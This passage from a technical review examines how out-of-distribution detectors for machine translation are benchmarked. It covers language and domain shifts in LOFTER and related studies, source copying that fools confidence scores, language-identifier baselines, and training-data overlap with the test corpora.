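| 21-30 | 1,614 | 5,580 |
| 31-40 | 1,508 | 6,039 |
| 41-50 | 1,503 | 6,706 |
| 51 or more | 2,794 | 7,043 |

The gap is narrowest for the shortest outputs, at about 2,200 points, and widest for outputs of length 41 to 50, at about 5,200. Averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, but short sentences are clearly harder. This matters for LOFTER because Tatoeba sentences are mostly short.

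### LOFTER's six pairs

Darrin and colleagues used the Helsinki suite, a set of freely available translation models for single language pairs, and took the IN sentences from the test sets released with the models. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on each pair. The last column is the share of IN sentences that the Rényi score (the version without references) wrongly flags when the threshold catches 95% of the foreign sentences.

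| Model's language | OOD text | OOD sentences listed | Rényi | Energy | Likelihood | Mahalanobis | False alarms, Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dutch, Tatoeba | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1% |
| German | French, news | 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1% |
| Spanish | French, news | 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Spanish | Portuguese, Tatoeba | 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 27% |
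| Spanish | Catalan, Tatoeba | 1,630 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Dutch | Afrikaans, Tatoeba | 1,373 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 67% |

(The six Mahalanobis figures average 0.81, although the paper's summary table gives 0.92 for language shifts.)

The paper's list of pairs gives Spanish Tatoeba as the IN corpus for the Dutch model. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the model scores 62 BLEU on its IN corpus, and a Dutch-English model could hardly score that high on Spanish.

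Half the pairs are so easy that they can't be used to rank good detectors, though they can still expose a bad one. On German-Dutch, German-French and Spanish-French, the Rényi score and its reference-based counterpart, the information projection, both reach 1.00, and even energy gets at least 0.97. On the other three pairs, which involve Portuguese, Catalan and Afrikaans, the projection falls to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.79, well below the Rényi score. These three pairs account for the whole difference between the two methods on language shifts.

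The results also vary across those three pairs. The Rényi score beats energy by 0.14 AUROC on Catalan but by only 0.03 on Afrikaans. With 1,373 Afrikaans sentences and 3,000 Dutch ones, the sampling error of a single AUROC is under 0.01, so the smaller lead is probably real, but it has little practical value when two thirds of ordinary Dutch sentences would trigger a false alarm.

Afrikaans is also the language the models translate best of the three, with a BLEU of 23.8, against 15.7 for Catalan and 15.4 for Portuguese. A language would plausibly be harder to detect from output probabilities when the model translates more of it correctly, though three pairs aren't enough to establish this.

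The French pairs also change the domain along with the language, because their OOD text is news and their IN text is Tatoeba. A detector that responded only to long, formal sentences would appear to detect French. Testing the same model on news in its own language would control for this. If Spanish news already scored an AUROC of 0.9 against Spanish Tatoeba, the French result would be little evidence that the detector recognizes French. LOFTER's list of datasets includes German and Spanish news commentary, which could be used for this control. French sentences from Tatoeba would be better still, because they would change the language without changing the domain.

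For the German model, the domain change probably isn't needed to explain the French result. Dutch Tatoeba, which changes only the language, already gives 1.00, and French is more distant from German than Dutch is. Spanish has no such comparison, because its two single-change pairs both score below 1.00.

### Copying the source

Malinin and Gales got nearly the opposite of the pattern LOFTER might suggest, in which distant languages are easy to detect and only close relatives are hard. They trained ten English-German models on 4.5 million sentence pairs and ten English-French models on 40.8 million, and used 3,003 English news sentences as the IN corpus. For the wrong-language tests, they took French and German sentences from the same news test set to keep the genre fixed. They also randomly shuffled the tokens of the English sentences and added 2,620 audiobook transcripts as an example of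 spoken English.

The table gives the AUROC of total uncertainty and of reverse mutual information (the "disagreement" columns), each computed from the ensemble's five best candidate translations.

| Input | English-German, total uncertainty | English-German, disagreement | English-French, total uncertainty | English-French, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken English | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
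| Shuffled English | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means a random German sentence usually looks *more* normal than a random English one. Malinin and Gales inspected the outputs and found the models were copying the foreign text into the translation with high confidence.

Copying defeats confidence-based scores because, once a model has started to copy, the next token is easy to predict from the source. An ordinary translation involves choices between synonyms and word orders, which spread the probability over several tokens. Suppose the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.95 and each token of an ordinary translation 0.75. The length-normalised negative log-likelihoods are then 0.05 and 0.29, so the copied text looks more in-distribution.

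A simple model shows the cost. Suppose a model copies a share $c$ of the OOD inputs, these copies score below every IN input, and the detector ranks all other OOD inputs above every IN input. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - c$$

An AUROC of 0.27 would mean that the model copied 73% of the French sentences. The real scores overlap more than the formula assumes, but the formula still shows why a detector that works perfectly on all the other sentences can score below chance.

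Darrin and colleagues show how copying varies in a table of fourteen Catalan sentences, which they chose as illustrations and did not sample at random. The model reproduced three of them exactly, including "Bon any nou!" (Happy New Year!), and three more with small changes in spelling. For example, "Jo sóc qui té la clau" (I'm the one who has the key) lost only its accents. In six others it translated some words and copied the rest, as in "Moltes congrats!" for "Moltes felicitats!" or "Ell m'ha dit that the seva house was haunted". Of the last two, one became the long run of the letter "a", and the other, about the liar who will steal, was the only one the model tried to translate in full. That attempt got a BLEU score of 12.2 and the untouched "Bon any nou!" got 16.0, so BLEU can't be relied on to identify copies.

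Malinin and Gales tested the explanation by feeding a prescribed text into the decoder instead of having the model generate its own output. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to that text. The IN data were ordinary English news and its correct translations.

| Source and prescribed output | English-German, total uncertainty | English-German, disagreement | English-French, total uncertainty | English-French, disagreement |
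|---|---|---|---|---|
| German source, English output | 0.983 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| French source, English output | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| English source copied | 0.622 | 0.827 | 0.394 | 0.874 |
| Target language copied | 0.224 | 0.671 | 0.288 | 0.800 |

Total uncertainty detects foreign input almost perfectly when copying is ruled out, but it fails again when copying is forced, most severely if the copied text is in the model's usual output language. The decoder is then continuing fluent German or French, so its probability stays concentrated on a few tokens. This is good evidence that copying causes most of the failure, although a prescribed output isn't what the model would produce by itself.

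Disagreement between the models is more reliable, but not in every case. In the first of these two tables, it is weakest on the less familiar languages, those that are neither the source nor the target, at 0.80 for French and 0.68 for German. Malinin and Gales suggest that the models copy an unfamiliar language so strongly that even this score is affected. For the English-German models, using five candidates instead of only the best one raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80 on French and from 0.76 to 0.89 on German, perhaps because the models still disagree about the alternatives to the copy.

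BLEU variance has the same weakness in principle. If every dropout run copies the source, all the outputs agree and the score is 0. Xiao and colleagues show five sampled translations of the Dutch sentence about debtor countries. One is close to a copy, beginning "De debitenlanden zouden hun", but the other four are wrong in different ways, so the score is still high.

A detector that examines the source text avoids the problem. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned mBART, a model pretrained on 25 languages, for English-German translation and tested it on French news. Most ensemble scores fell below chance, while the Mahalanobis distance between encoder vectors gave the best results. Their examples show why. When the model copied a French sentence about someone's human side coming out, the probability-based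 uncertainty was 0.05 and the encoder distance was 0.97, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ordinary English question "So what?", which the model mistranslated as "Was also?", the uncertainty was 0.99 and the distance was 0.39. Any uncertainty threshold that flags the French sentence therefore also flags the English one.

Oddly, the ensembles did much worse here than in the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that Malinin and Gales started each model from different random weights, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues started all five from the same pretrained mBART. Models with the same starting point may well copy in the same way. For an English-Russian version of the model, other scores did slightly better than the encoder distance on French.

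LOFTER's 1.00 on French still needs explaining, because the Rényi score also measures confidence. The IN corpus may be part of the reason. The Spanish model scores a BLEU of about 60 on Tatoeba, while the ensembles of Malinin and Gales score 30 on English-German news. Translating a short, predictable sentence involves few choices, so a model should be very confident about it, and even a fairly confident copy may look unusual by comparison. This is only a guess, because the models and scores also differ. Scoring the same French sentences against both Spanish news and Spanish Tatoeba would test it.

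Benchmarks should report how often the model copies its input, and give the AUROC separately for copied and uncopied inputs. Word overlap between source and output is enough to find most complete copies, but it would wrongly flag some names, numbers and titles, which a good translation also leaves unchanged.

### Would a language identifier solve the task?

A language identifier is a program that estimates which language a text is in, typically from its words or short sequences of letters. It can be used as a detector without any access to the translation model. For a Spanish-English system the score is

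$$a_{\text{LID}}(x) = 1 - P(\text{Spanish} \mid x)$$

Xiao and colleagues anticipate the objection, saying that they aim only to test whether their uncertainty measure responds to unfamiliar data, not to solve language detection. That is a reasonable aim. They also ruled out one simple alternative, sentence length. Keeping the 20% of German test sentences ranked best by length gave a BLEU of 29.6, below the 32.1 from choosing at random and far below the 42.9 from BLEU variance. They didn't make the same comparison with a language identifier, and LOFTER's baselines don't include one either.

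The omission matters more for a benchmark, which is supposed to show which tool to use. For example, one of the additional tests by Darrin and colleagues uses a large translation model that Facebook entered in a 2019 competition. The test is labelled "RUS-DEU", which by the paper's convention means that a model for Russian receives German. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.74 and the likelihood score reached 0.47. Russian uses the Cyrillic alphabet and German the Latin one, so a rule that counts Cyrillic letters would separate the two almost perfectly.

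Catalan and Spanish share an alphabet, which makes the rule harder to write. Spanish doesn't use grave accents or the letter "ç", but only five of the fourteen Catalan examples contain either. A dictionary would do better, because each example has at least one word whose spelling doesn't exist in Spanish. Even so, "A en Tom li agrada la tecnologia" (Tom likes technology) almost passes for Spanish, especially from a user who leaves out accents.

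Language identifiers make most of their mistakes on short texts and closely related languages, and LOFTER's three unsaturated pairs involve both. "Tom canta" (Tom sings), for example, is correct Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, so no method or human reader can tell from the sentence which file it came from. The best possible score on these pairs is therefore below 1.00. It may be quite close to 1.00, but a benchmark should measure it before treating 0.91 on Catalan as impressive or poor.

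A language identifier also gives more useful information than an anomaly score. If it detects Catalan, the system can send the sentence to a Catalan model or ask the user to change the setting, whereas an anomaly score shows only that the input is unusual. But an identifier does not assess the translation, so it also flags Catalan sentences that the Spanish model handles well enough. It is also little help with unfamiliar English. For example, the shuffled sentences of Malinin and Gales consist entirely of English tokens, so an identifier that relies on common words would probably accept them.

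It makes sense to run at least one good language identifier on every language pair and report its AUROC in the same table as the other detectors, with separate figures for short and long sentences. If the identifier reaches 1.00, the pair can still be used to check an uncertainty score, but it isn't evidence that the score is needed to recognise the language. A harder test would keep only the foreign sentences that the identifier mistakes for the expected language and count how many the detector catches, which would measure what the detector adds.

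### What counts as a foreign language for a multilingual model?

Building a language shift depends on knowing which languages the model was built to read, which is obvious for a Spanish-English model. The case Vazhentsev and colleagues used is less clear-cut, because French was absent from the English-German tuning but is one of mBART's 25 pretraining languages. The model translated another of their French inputs, "Du chant classique pour adolescents" (classical singing for teenagers), as "Klassisches Gesang für Jugendliche", which is right except for one grammatical ending. The encoder distance gave the input a score of 0.99, which matches the benchmark's out-of-distribution label, but the model had plainly processed the French.

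Darrin and colleagues tried the construction on two multilingual models. BLOOMZ is a large language model tuned to follow instructions in many languages, but its developers didn't specifically include German in the training data. The researchers had it translate Tatoeba sentences into English, with languages from its training list as the IN corpus and German as the OOD corpus. NLLB (No Language Left Behind), Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, needs a tag for the source language. Since it is hard to find a truly foreign language for NLLB, the researchers gave it text in one language with the tag for another.

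| Detector | BLOOMZ, German input | NLLB, wrong language tag |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Average MSP | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Rényi against uniform | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Rényi projection | 0.71 | not reported |

On BLOOMZ, every detector that works without references is close to chance. The best result, 0.71, comes from the Rényi projection, which still flags about 80% of IN sentences when set to catch 95% of the German ones. This reverses the ranking on LOFTER's close pairs, where the version without references was ahead.

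The low scores have at least two possible explanations. The detectors may have failed, or German may not be very foreign to BLOOMZ. Developers list the training languages they chose to include, but large collections of web text nearly always contain others. German can enter through quotations, bilingual pages, song titles or code comments. Training on related languages may also help the model handle German. If BLOOMZ translates German tolerably, a detector that fails to separate it from the declared languages is not obviously wrong.

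Comparing the BLEU score for German with those for the declared languages would help decide between these explanations, but the results for BLOOMZ cover only detection. Searching the training corpus for German would be more direct, if the corpus is public, but finding a small amount wouldn't show whether it was enough for the model to learn from. When developers don't publish the corpus, outsiders can only test how well the model translates, which measures its competence rather than what was in its training data.

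Mixing the declared languages into one IN corpus can also hide differences between them. A multilingual model learns from much more text in some of these languages than in others, and its outputs for the rarer ones may be as uncertain as its outputs for German. Suppose German gets an AUROC of 0.95 against French and 0.45 against a language with very little training text. Mixing the two in equal parts gives 0.70, which is far from both results. Reporting German against each declared language separately would avoid this.

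The likelihood score clearly performs best with NLLB, although it does poorly on most of LOFTER's ordinary language pairs. Darrin and colleagues call this a negative result for their methods and explain that the inputs aren't OOD, because the model can read both languages and the text only contradicts the tag. They add that the model remains well calibrated on such input, meaning its probabilities still reflect how reliable its output is.

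Their explanation is convincing, so the 0.80 result should be reported separately from the Catalan and Afrikaans ones. Averaging them would mix two tasks that favour different detectors. A wrong tag is a mismatch between the tag and the text of an input. It is still worth detecting, since users do pick the wrong language from a menu, but a language identifier can check for it directly.

BLOOMZ and NLLB both date from 2022, and newer models generally cover more languages, so a language's absence from a published list has become less reliable evidence that it is unfamiliar. A user can also put a word list or a short grammar into a large language model's prompt, which may improve its handling of a language without changing its training data. Darrin and colleagues point out that language models typically train on around 100 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Most of the others have little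 written text, and hardly any have the translated test sentences that a benchmark needs.

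## How is a domain shift built from medical, parliamentary and general-language text?

To build a domain shift, the designer uses ordinary sentences as the IN corpus and medicine leaflets or parliamentary speeches as the OOD corpus, all in the language the model expects. This is as simple as building a language shift, but the OOD labels are less reliable because the model may have been trained on similar text. A developer of a Spanish-English model has good reason to train it on Spanish medicine leaflets if a translated set is free to download, but no reason to train it on Catalan.

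### The corpora

Most of the corpora come from OPUS, a public collection of texts aligned sentence by sentence with their translations. It covers over 600 languages and contains about 20 billion sentences and fragments (Tiedemann, Aulamo and colleagues, 2022, *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT*). OPUS-MT, a project built on OPUS, produced the Helsinki models that LOFTER tests.

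| Corpus | Contents | What else sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba | everyday sentences from volunteers | about seven tokens per sentence |
| EMEA | documents of the European Medicines Agency | headings, doses, recurring warnings |
| Europarl | debates of the European Parliament | long sentences, formal address |
| News Commentary | articles on politics and economics | edited prose |
| Law | legal texts | numbered articles, cross-references |
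| IT | software text | menu labels, commands, placeholders |
| Koran (Tanzil) | translations of the Koran | old-fashioned style, refrains |
| Subtitles | film and television dialogue | short lines, dashes between speakers |

OPUS's *Tatoeba v2* page lists 21.29 million tokens in 2.94 million fragments, which gives an average sentence length of about 7 tokens. Europarl consists of parliamentary debates, although Darrin and colleagues describe it as legal text. It is a different corpus from the law set that Ren and colleagues use.

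### Building a pair

1. Fix the model and find out what its developers trained it on. The same two corpora can form a shift for one model and not for another. NVIDIA's *Neural Machine Translation (NMT) model to translate from German to English*, for example, learned from both Europarl and News Commentary, so pairing those two would compare one familiar corpus with another.

2. Choose the IN set. Held-out text from the training corpora is the safest choice. Darrin and colleagues assumed that the test sets released with the Helsinki models match what the models learned from.

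3. Sample the shifted set at random from the whole corpus. Neighbouring lines usually come from the same document, so the first 3,000 lines of EMEA might cover only a few medicines.

4. Remove duplicates within each set, between the two sets, and between each set and the training data. Tiedemann and colleagues warn that duplicates are frequent across OPUS. Their tool OpusFilter can delete repeated sentences, and can also delete sentences from one corpus that occur in another. *Improving Multi-lingual Alignment Through Soft Contrastive Learning* (2024) took this precaution with Tatoeba, removing from the training data any sentence that also appeared in a separate Tatoeba test set.

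5. Match sentence length. One way is to sort both corpora into bands (5 to 9 tokens, 10 to 14, and so on) and draw the same number of sentences from each band.

6. Record the versions. Helsinki-NLP's *The Open Parallel Corpus*, the repository for OPUS, has a separate directory for each release of a corpus. The file format matters too. OPUS removes duplicate pairs from its translation-memory files but apparently not from its plain-text ones, so two people who both download "EMEA" can end up with different test sets. OpusFilter keeps all its settings in a single configuration file, which a benchmark could publish alongside its results.

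### LOFTER's four pairs

LOFTER has two Spanish and two German domain pairs, with 3,000 sentences in each corpus. The paper's list of pairs repeats the two German rows and omits the Spanish ones. It also gives Tatoeba as the German IN corpus, whereas the result tables give news. News is probably correct, because the German model's BLEU score on its IN corpus is only 34.1. That is normal for news but far too low for Tatoeba's short everyday sentences, on which the Spanish and Dutch models score about 60.

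This is more than a misprint, because the paper's description of LOFTER counts news among the shifted domains, which are abnormal input, while the German results treat news as normal input.

The table gives BLEU without filtering and the share of each OOD corpus that two detectors reject when the threshold rejects about 20% of IN sentences. Random rejection at this rate would also remove about 20% of each OOD corpus.

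| Model | IN corpus | OOD corpus | BLEU, IN | BLEU, OOD | OOD rejected, Rényi score | OOD rejected, Rényi projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Tatoeba | Europarl | 59.6 | 33.2 | 54% | 89% |
| Spanish | Tatoeba | EMEA | 59.6 | 59.4 | 20% | 95% |
| German | news | Europarl | 34.1 | 28.4 | 38% | 6% |
| German | news | EMEA | 34.1 | 52.2 | 7% | 62% |

BLEU falls by 26 points on Spanish Europarl and by 6 on another pair, and barely changes on a third. On the fourth, the German model scores 18 points higher on out-of-distribution medical text than on in-distribution news, which suggests that it translates the medical text much better, at least as measured by BLEU. The average fall of less than four points is therefore a poor summary of how domain shifts affect translation. Only Spanish Europarl shows the clear drop in quality expected of out-of-distribution text.

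The two detectors' results differ most on EMEA. The Rényi score rejects Spanish medical text no more often than chance, while the projection rejects nearly all of it. Both results make sense if the model is confident on the medical leaflets but their vocabulary differs from Tatoeba's. In German, by contrast, the projection rejects only 6% of the Europarl speeches but about 19% of the IN news corpus, so the speeches are closer to the reference set than the news is.

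The rejection rates also conflict with the published AUROCs. On German EMEA, the Rényi score has a reported AUROC of 0.86. (It gets 0.76 on Spanish Europarl, and its other two results, 0.71 and 0.89, appear to belong to German Europarl and Spanish EMEA respectively.) AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD sentences caught against the share of IN sentences wrongly flagged. If the detector catches only 7% of the medical text when it flags 20% of the news, the curve can be at most 0.07 high over the first fifth of its width and at most 1 high after that:

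$$\text{AUROC} \le 0.20 \times 0.07 + 0.80 \times 1 = 0.814$$

An AUROC of 0.86 is therefore impossible unless the two experiments used different settings or opposite score directions. The average MSP results suggest the second explanation. A threshold on this score that rejects about 20% of IN text rejects 76% of German EMEA but only 10% of Afrikaans, yet the published AUROCs are almost the same, at 0.85 and 0.83. The simplest explanation is that the evaluation reversed the score for only one pair. If so, a high AUROC on EMEA shows that the detector separates medical text from news, but it may rate the medical text as *more* normal.

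### Ren and colleagues' English-French test

Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that models can be unusually confident about medical text. The team trained an English-French model on data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Held-out data from the same source served as the IN corpus, and the table compares nine other test sets. "Overlap" measures shared word sequences, and "relative distance" is the relative Mahalanobis distance computed from the encoder.

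| Test set | Overlap | BLEU | AUROC, relative distance | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out IN data | 8.3 | 41.8 | | |
| Law | 7.7 | 53.8 | 0.389 | 0.392 |
| News discussions, development set | 5.1 | 30.9 | 0.866 | 0.496 |
| News, 2014 | 4.9 | 39.8 | 0.798 | 0.570 |
| News discussions, test set | 4.6 | 37.9 | 0.863 | 0.494 |
| Medical | 4.3 | 34.2 | 0.840 | 0.363 |
| IT | 4.0 | 28.3 | 0.959 | 0.343 |
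| Koran | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.957 | 0.657 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 | 22.8 | 0.969 | 0.359 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.943 | 0.633 |

Perplexity has an AUROC below 0.5 on medical, IT and subtitle text, so the model tends to be more confident there than on its own held-out data. The relative distance detects all three sets well, so the encoder vectors evidently contain domain information that the output probabilities lack.

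Law is the exception. Ren and colleagues tried nine scores on it, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.511. To find out why, they measured how many of the distinct word sequences in each test set also occur in the training data. If $G_n$ is the set of distinct sequences of $n$ words, the overlap is

$$O_n = \frac{|G_n(\text{test}) \cap G_n(\text{train})|}{|G_n(\text{test})|}$$

The overall overlap is the geometric mean of the $n$-gram overlaps for $n$ from 1 to 4. For law, these are 48.8%, 16.1%, 4.2% and 1.1%, which gives an overall overlap of 7.7%. Law has the highest single-word overlap, above the 45.4% for held-out IN data, and its overall overlap is second only to that of the held-out data. Ren and colleagues conclude that law resembles the training domain in its surface features, which may explain the low AUROCs.

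The overlap analysis is a useful measure of shared vocabulary and phrasing, but it can't show whether the model was trained on particular sentences from the law set. Ren and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 sentences, including one from the training data, while the full English-French training sets contain tens of millions. Even if every law sentence also appeared in the training data, a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss nearly all the copies.

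Law also shows how the background corpus affects the relative distance. The plain Mahalanobis distance from the training data gives an AUROC of 0.511, so legal sentences are about as far from the centre of the training data as ordinary held-out ones. Subtracting the distance from a web corpus lowers the AUROC to 0.389, presumably because legal prose is unlike typical web text. Using sentences from another web corpus as the background lowers it to 0.269. Ren and colleagues say that their method isn't particularly sensitive to this choice, which is fair for most test sets but not for law.

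Across the nine sets, the rank correlation between overlap and the AUROC of the relative distance is about −0.75, and between BLEU and that AUROC it is about −0.92. The corpora that this detector separates best from in-domain text are generally those that the model translates worst. Nine corpora are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but these results support the labels better than LOFTER's EMEA results do. They are weak evidence about individual sentences, which a detector has to score for selective generation.

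Reddit comments fit the pattern less well. They come from MTNT, a test set that *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* presents as a challenge for models trained on news and parliamentary proceedings. The detector separates them easily, at 0.943, yet their BLEU of 32.0 is slightly higher than that of one of the news-discussion sets. They score higher than IT text on BLEU but lower on BLEURT, a trained measure of translation quality. Law ranks first and the Koran last on both measures.

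Ren and colleagues count the 2014 news set as OOD, but they also use it to report their model's general quality, as is standard practice. Its AUROC of 0.798 suggests that even a standard test set can differ measurably from a random sample of the training data. A deployed detector with a strict threshold might reject much of the ordinary news that users send.

### Five domains in order of distance

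A benchmark can also grade its corpora by their distance from the IN data. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, using a Chinese-English model trained on 2.1 million news sentence pairs. They took 1,000 news sentences as the IN corpus and 1,000 sentences from each of five OPUS corpora.

Their detector learns a confidence value $c_t$ between 0 and 1 for each output token. During training, the model can get a hint in the form of the correct token $y_t$, which the method mixes into the prediction $p_t$:

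$$p'_t = c_t\, p_t + (1-c_t)\, y_t$$

Training mixes more of the correct answer into the prediction when the confidence $c_t$ is low, but it also adds a penalty proportional to $-\log c_t$. The model therefore reduces its total loss by keeping $c_t$ high where it predicts well and lowering it where its own prediction would give a high loss. At test time the model gets no hints, and a low average $c_t$ suggests an unfamiliar input.

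The table follows Lu and colleagues' order, from farthest to nearest. They based the order on the share of unknown words, sentence length and the variety of subjects.

| OOD corpus | Unknown words | Average length | AUROC, model probability | AUROC, learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 1.45% | 30.2 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Koran | 1.36% | 34.2 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| Covid-19 texts | 1.21% | 30.3 | 0.641 | 0.721 |
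| TED talks | 1.04% | 19.0 | 0.635 | 0.684 |
| News Commentary | 1.00% | 23.8 | 0.641 | 0.701 |

The results don't follow the order well. The Koran is much easier to detect than the corpus ranked farther away, a news corpus that shares its genre with the training data. Among the other four corpora, the AUROC of the learned confidence varies only from 0.684 to 0.721. The share of unknown words ranges only from 1.00% to 1.45%, so it was unlikely to separate the domains sharply. The thesis that introduced MTNT notes that there is no straightforward way to measure how far apart two samples of text are, so a grading based on a few surface features is best treated as a hypothesis to test against the results.

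The IN sentences average 22.5 words and the Koran verses 34.2, so length could explain part of the Koran's score, but probably not most of it. The WMT news and Covid-19 sentences also average over 30 words and are much harder to detect. Ren and colleagues report a high AUROC on the Koran with a different language pair and detector, which also suggests that the style itself is unusual.

### Were the shifted corpora in the training data?

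The most serious doubt about LOFTER's labels is that the translation model may have been trained on the medical and parliamentary text. Darrin and colleagues describe the medical case as an everyday-language model being given rare technical terms. But Tiedemann and colleagues say that OPUS-MT models build on the OPUS collection, which includes EMEA (medical) and Europarl (parliamentary). According to *Samanantar* (2021), a paper on Indian languages that used OPUS-MT models for comparison, the developers trained them on all parallel sources available from OPUS. Helsinki-NLP's documentation for the English-German model, the reverse direction of the one in LOFTER, lists the training dataset only as "opus".

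The German-English and Spanish-English models probably learned from EMEA and Europarl, since the developers would have had to exclude both deliberately to avoid it. This is an inference, because the evidence here doesn't list the exact corpora used to train those models. It is surprising that this wasn't checked, because the training sets are public.

If EMEA was in the training data, the high BLEU scores could be explained by the model having learned the vocabulary of medicine leaflets and perhaps having seen some of the test sentences with their reference translations. Tatoeba supplies test data for these models, which developers normally keep out of training. The model may therefore have seen more of the OOD sentences than of the IN ones, the opposite of what the labels imply.

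A low detection score on EMEA is then not evidence of a bad detector. The Rényi score performs at chance level on Spanish EMEA, which may be the correct result if that text is as familiar to the model as Tatoeba.

The pair can still test whether a detector flags text outside the model's intended use. Suppose a company offers a translation model for tourists and wants to flag medical documents, even if the model was trained on such text, because mistakes in them are dangerous. A reference set of tourist sentences gives a detector the information it needs to do this, but a no-reference detector lacks that information because the model's output doesn't indicate which part of the training data the company regards as normal. Benchmark designers should therefore state whether "out of distribution" means outside the training data or outside the intended use.

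Overlap with the training data can make a detector seem better or worse than it is. If the model was trained on the OOD corpus, its outputs on that corpus will look confident, and a confidence-based detector will seem worse. If it was trained on the IN test sentences, they will look unusually normal, and almost any detector will seem better. If it was trained on both, the effects may partly cancel.

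Newer systems make the problem harder to avoid. *MEXMA* (2024) trains a multilingual sentence encoder on EMEA, the Koran, Tatoeba, Covid-19 texts, TED talks and subtitles, among other sources. These cover three of Lu and colleagues' five domains and both corpora in LOFTER's Spanish medical pair. A detector that used this encoder would be measuring distances between kinds of text the encoder was trained on. Statmt's *EMNLP 2026* page lists Tatoeba and a 2024 release of the subtitle corpus among the training data for Czech-Ukrainian translation. Training on everything in such lists would leave no unseen everyday sentences in Tatoeba unless developers set some aside. The list gives dated versions, so a benchmark designer can check which release a system could have used.

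### Length, formatting, repetition and translated text

Even without any overlap, two corpora can differ in ways that have little to do with their subject. Length is the most obvious. Suppose Tatoeba sentences average 7 tokens with a standard deviation of 3, and parliamentary sentences average 25 with a standard deviation of 12. If both lengths follow a bell curve, a detector that only counts tokens has an AUROC of

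$$\Phi\left(\frac{25-7}{\sqrt{3^2+12^2}}\right) \approx 0.93$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Apart from the Tatoeba average, these numbers are invented, but the gap is realistic, and 0.93 is higher than any of the Rényi score's results on LOFTER's domain pairs. A score doesn't have to measure length directly to benefit. Averages over short outputs fluctuate more than averages over long ones, and the first token of a sentence is often harder to predict than the rest.

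Matching the lengths removes this shortcut, but the benchmark then compares unusual parts of both corpora. The shortest lines in a parliamentary record are often procedural, such as an announcement that a debate is closed, and long sentences are untypical of Tatoeba. It seems best to publish results for both the natural and the matched samples, because a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.60 after matching would show that the detector was mostly responding to length. It is better to match on source length than output length, since a model can produce an output of almost any length when the input is unfamiliar.

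A detector can also use formatting as a shortcut, even if its encoder represents nothing about medicine or computing. EMEA comes from PDF documents, so it contains headings, list items and broken lines. Software text contains menu labels and placeholders, and subtitles often begin with a dash. To test for this shortcut, one can add the formatting to IN sentences, for example by putting a section number or a dash in front of them. If their anomaly scores rise to the level of the OOD corpus, the detector is responding to formatting.

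Repetition mainly reduces how much evidence a sample contains. Medicine leaflets repeat the same warnings about storage, children and pregnancy. If a sample of 3,000 lines consists of six copies each of 500 distinct sentences, it has only as much information as those 500 sentences, and the sampling error is about 2.4 times larger than the nominal size suggests. A model that translates a standard warning perfectly also gets credit for it six times. A random split of such a corpus will put copies of the same sentences in both the training and held-out sets, so holding out 3,000 lines doesn't guarantee unseen text.

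The last confound is translationese, the tendency of translated text to stay close to its original and to be plainer than text written directly in a language. The European Medicines Agency works mainly in English, so much of the German and Spanish in EMEA is probably translated from English. LOFTER's models translate it back, which is easier than translating text first written in German or Spanish. This may explain some of the high BLEU on EMEA even if the models never saw the documents. In Ren and colleagues' Koran test, the English source and the French reference both derive from an Arabic original, and the two translators may have interpreted a verse differently. A good French translation of the English can therefore score badly, so the BLEU of 12.9 probably makes the model look worse than it is.

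These effects also make BLEU scores less comparable across domains. A leaflet's standard phrases have standard translations, while everyday sentences often have several good translations, only one of which is in the reference. Translations of Spanish EMEA and Tatoeba may therefore differ in quality despite their similar scores of 59.4 and 59.6. Still, scores this close show that a difference in subject isn't enough to justify the label "out of distribution".

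### Checking that a pair is valid

The designer should first search the full training corpus, not just a sample, for exact and near copies of the IN and OOD sentences, and publish the rate for each set. The Tatoeba Translation Challenge, a data release from the OPUS-MT project, makes this fairly easy because it provides separate training, development and test files for each language pair. If the training data are secret, the safest substitute is text written after the model's release. Such text can't have been in the training data, although a new leaflet may still repeat old phrases.

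A second check is to include trivial detectors in the results table, for the same reason that a language identifier belongs in the table for a language shift. Detectors based on sentence length, the share of digits and punctuation, or the share of words missing from a common-word list would each take a few lines of code.

It also helps to test the detector without a domain shift. Two random halves of the IN corpus should give an AUROC close to 0.5. A second corpus of the same kind, such as news from another publisher, shows how much a change of source alone raises the AUROC. If German medical text gets 0.86 against one news corpus, and a second news corpus gets 0.80 against the first, most of the apparent medical effect could come from the change of source.

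Papers should report translation quality beside every AUROC, with at least one measure besides BLEU and preferably some human ratings. A pair of corpora can still be valid if the model translates the OOD corpus well. But when it translates both corpora equally well and probably saw the OOD one in training, as with Spanish EMEA, there is little reason to label that corpus OOD.

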